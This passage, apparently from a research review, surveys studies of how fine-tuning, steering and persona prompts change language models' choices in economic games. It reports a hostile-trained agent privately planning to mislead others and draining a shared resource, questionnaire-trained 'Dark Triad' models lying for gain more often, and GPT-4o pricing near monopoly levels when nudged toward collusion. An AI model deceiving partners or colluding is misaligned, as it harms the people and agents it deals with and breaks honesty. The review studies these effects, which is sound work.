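A simulation of a shared resource suggests that the change went beyond distrust. When one agent with hostile training joined four others, all 15 groups exhausted the resource before the planned 12 months ended. When the added agent was friendly, the resource lasted in 14 of 15 groups. In every run, the hostile agent privately planned to mislead the others in its first month. That is hard to explain by caution alone, though caution might lead an agent to take more if it expects others to take too much.

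### Training on a formula for preferences

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on worked answers to a single game rather than on documents. The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. They created a "rational" and a "moral" version of the model, each from 400 examples. The answers in the rational examples maximized the player's own expected points. Those in the moral examples weighted these points equally with what the player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

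The table shows how the versions behaved in the training game and in two others. The last column shows what a player who wants only points would do.

| Decision | GPT-4o before | Rational version | Moral version | Player who wants only points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate as first player | 97% | 100% | 98% | Depends on expectations |
| Prisoner's dilemma: return cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
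| Trust game: invest | 97% | 100% | 99% | Depends on expectations |
| Trust game: return money | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% | Depends on expectations |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

The rational version learned to exploit a cooperative first player, and this partly carried over to the trust game, where it returned money less often. But it also became much less willing to accept unequal offers in the ultimatum game, where a player who wants only points should always accept them. In one version, the responder got 15 points for accepting an unequal split and 10 for refusing. GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time before training, while the rational version never accepted.

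The model may have learned part of the answer format instead of the preference. The training answers listed the first player's decision and then the second player's, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A payoff maximizer never returns cooperation in this game, so the second number in the rational examples was always 0. A model that had partly learned to put 0 second would return less money and accept fewer offers, as the rational version did.

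This can't readily explain why the moral version also accepted fewer offers. According to Lu and colleagues, a player with the moral preference should offer an unequal split in the ultimatum game and accept any offer. The moral version instead always offered an equal split and refused about half the unequal offers it received. Training on one game therefore changed both versions' choices in several games, but not always as the formula predicts. To check how much the answer format contributed, a tester could reverse the meanings of 0 and 1 in half the examples.

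### Training on personality questionnaires

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models on questionnaires about the antisocial traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). The training data contained no games, and the smallest set had only 36 questions. Every answer expressed the trait as strongly as possible, but half were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models couldn't succeed simply by learning to agree.

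Training on any one trait raised scores for all three on a different questionnaire, and training on the opposite answers lowered them. Models trained on the antisocial answers for all three traits also approved of harmful acts more often in moral dilemmas. When both the rules and the consequences were reasons against the act, approval rose from 22% to 44%.

In the task closest to a dictator game, the model could lie to another player about their payoffs. When lying earned the model more and the other player less, the original models lied 34% of the time and models trained on all three traits lied 48% of the time. Honesty barely changed when it would help the other player, falling from 80% to 77%. Training only on narcissism had larger effects, raising harmful lying to 54% and lowering helpful honesty to 60%.

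These results suggest that training on descriptions of character can change what a model does as well as how it describes itself. But the change was uneven, and the models never had to decide how much of their own money to give away. Training could make a model more willing to lie for money without making it less generous when there is nothing to gain from lying. Lulla and colleagues also treated several runs of the same model as separate observations in their statistical tests, so the small change in honesty is less certain than the large changes in questionnaire scores.

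### Personas and moods

Persona prompts can produce equally large changes without any training. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open-weight models five personas, ranging from fair and cooperative to ruthlessly selfish. In the ultimatum game, the models could either split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. They offered the equal split 91% of the time with the least selfish persona, 42% with the middle one and 17% with the most selfish. Among people grouped by their answers to a personality questionnaire, the share of equal offers fell from 90% in the least selfish group to 34% in the most selfish.

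As responders, the models decided whether to accept €8 or leave both players with nothing. They accepted about 80% of the time on average, and the rate did not rise or fall steadily as the personas became more selfish. It was 69% for the least selfish persona, 92% for the middle one and 75% for the most selfish. But the models' explanations changed a great deal, mentioning fairness less and personal gain more as the persona became more selfish. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the personas changed the models' language without a corresponding change in motivation.

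However, a change in motivation may not affect this choice. A selfish player accepts because €8 is better than nothing, while one who cares about the proposer accepts because refusing would cost the proposer €32. Only a player who wants to punish unfairness, or who strongly dislikes having less than the proposer, has a reason to refuse.

People with more selfish personalities did refuse the offer far more often. They may have been willing to lose money to hurt the proposer. The most selfish persona described someone who would harm others "for personal gain", but refusing €8 brings no gain, so a model could follow this description closely and still accept.

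For responders, the choice of model explained 42% of the variation in acceptance, compared with 4% for the persona's direct effect. Five models accepted every offer whatever their persona. When a separate prompt spelled out what each persona implied for the payoffs, more selfish personas became more likely to accept in the five models tested with it, but the models' acceptance rates also moved further from people's.

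These personas should affect a model only while they are in the prompt, like the profiles that Saponara and colleagues used and the induced sadness described in the first section. A tester comparing a persona with fine-tuning should therefore run the fine-tuned model without a persona.

### Changed models and future partners

Researchers have studied repetition and reputation much less than one-shot giving. The table shows which parts of the battery each experiment included, and anything resembling a test of repetition or reputation.

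| Source | Change | Parts of the battery | Closest test of repetition or reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Steering | Plain game, public good | None |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Steering | Plain game | Situations in which the other player had behaved badly |
| Ma | Steering | Plain game, with an option to take in some trials | Meeting the recipient later |
| Jiao and colleagues | Reward for own points | Plain game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, as training |
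| Kumar and colleagues | Documents about users | Dictator game with tripled gifts | Records of past exchanges; a resource shared for 12 months |
| Lu and colleagues | Examples from a formula | None | Two sellers setting prices repeatedly |
| Lulla and colleagues | Questionnaire answers | None | None |
| Ferraz and colleagues | Personas | None | None |

None of these experiments appears to have varied the recipient's need or let an uninvolved observer punish a dictator. When they included a record of past behaviour, it was the other player's, so the model could respond to that player's reputation but couldn't improve its own by giving more.

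In Ma's experiment, a dictator told to expect a later meeting with the recipient might change how much it gives because it hopes for a favour, wants to avoid an awkward conversation or cares more about someone it will meet. Steering the gender direction also changed the effect of the later meeting in some cases, although Ma had designed the method to leave the other factors unchanged.

In Lu and colleagues' price-setting experiment, the sellers interacted repeatedly, but cooperation between them came at the buyers' expense. Under instructions that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to those of a monopoly, and the moral version set the lowest. When the instructions emphasized competition, the moral version set prices below the level at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. Counting high prices as cooperation would make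 the original model look the most prosocial, even though its prices were the worst for buyers.

The easiest way to fill part of this gap would be to apply Zhang and colleagues' direction to the private and on-record versions of the dictator game. As the previous section's table shows, a stronger equal-split rule should move both gifts towards 50, while greater concern for reputation should raise only the on-record gift. Qwen 2.5-7B would suit this test better than Llama because it starts well below an equal split. The tester would need to build a new direction for Qwen, because a direction from one model's internal activity can't simply be added to another's.
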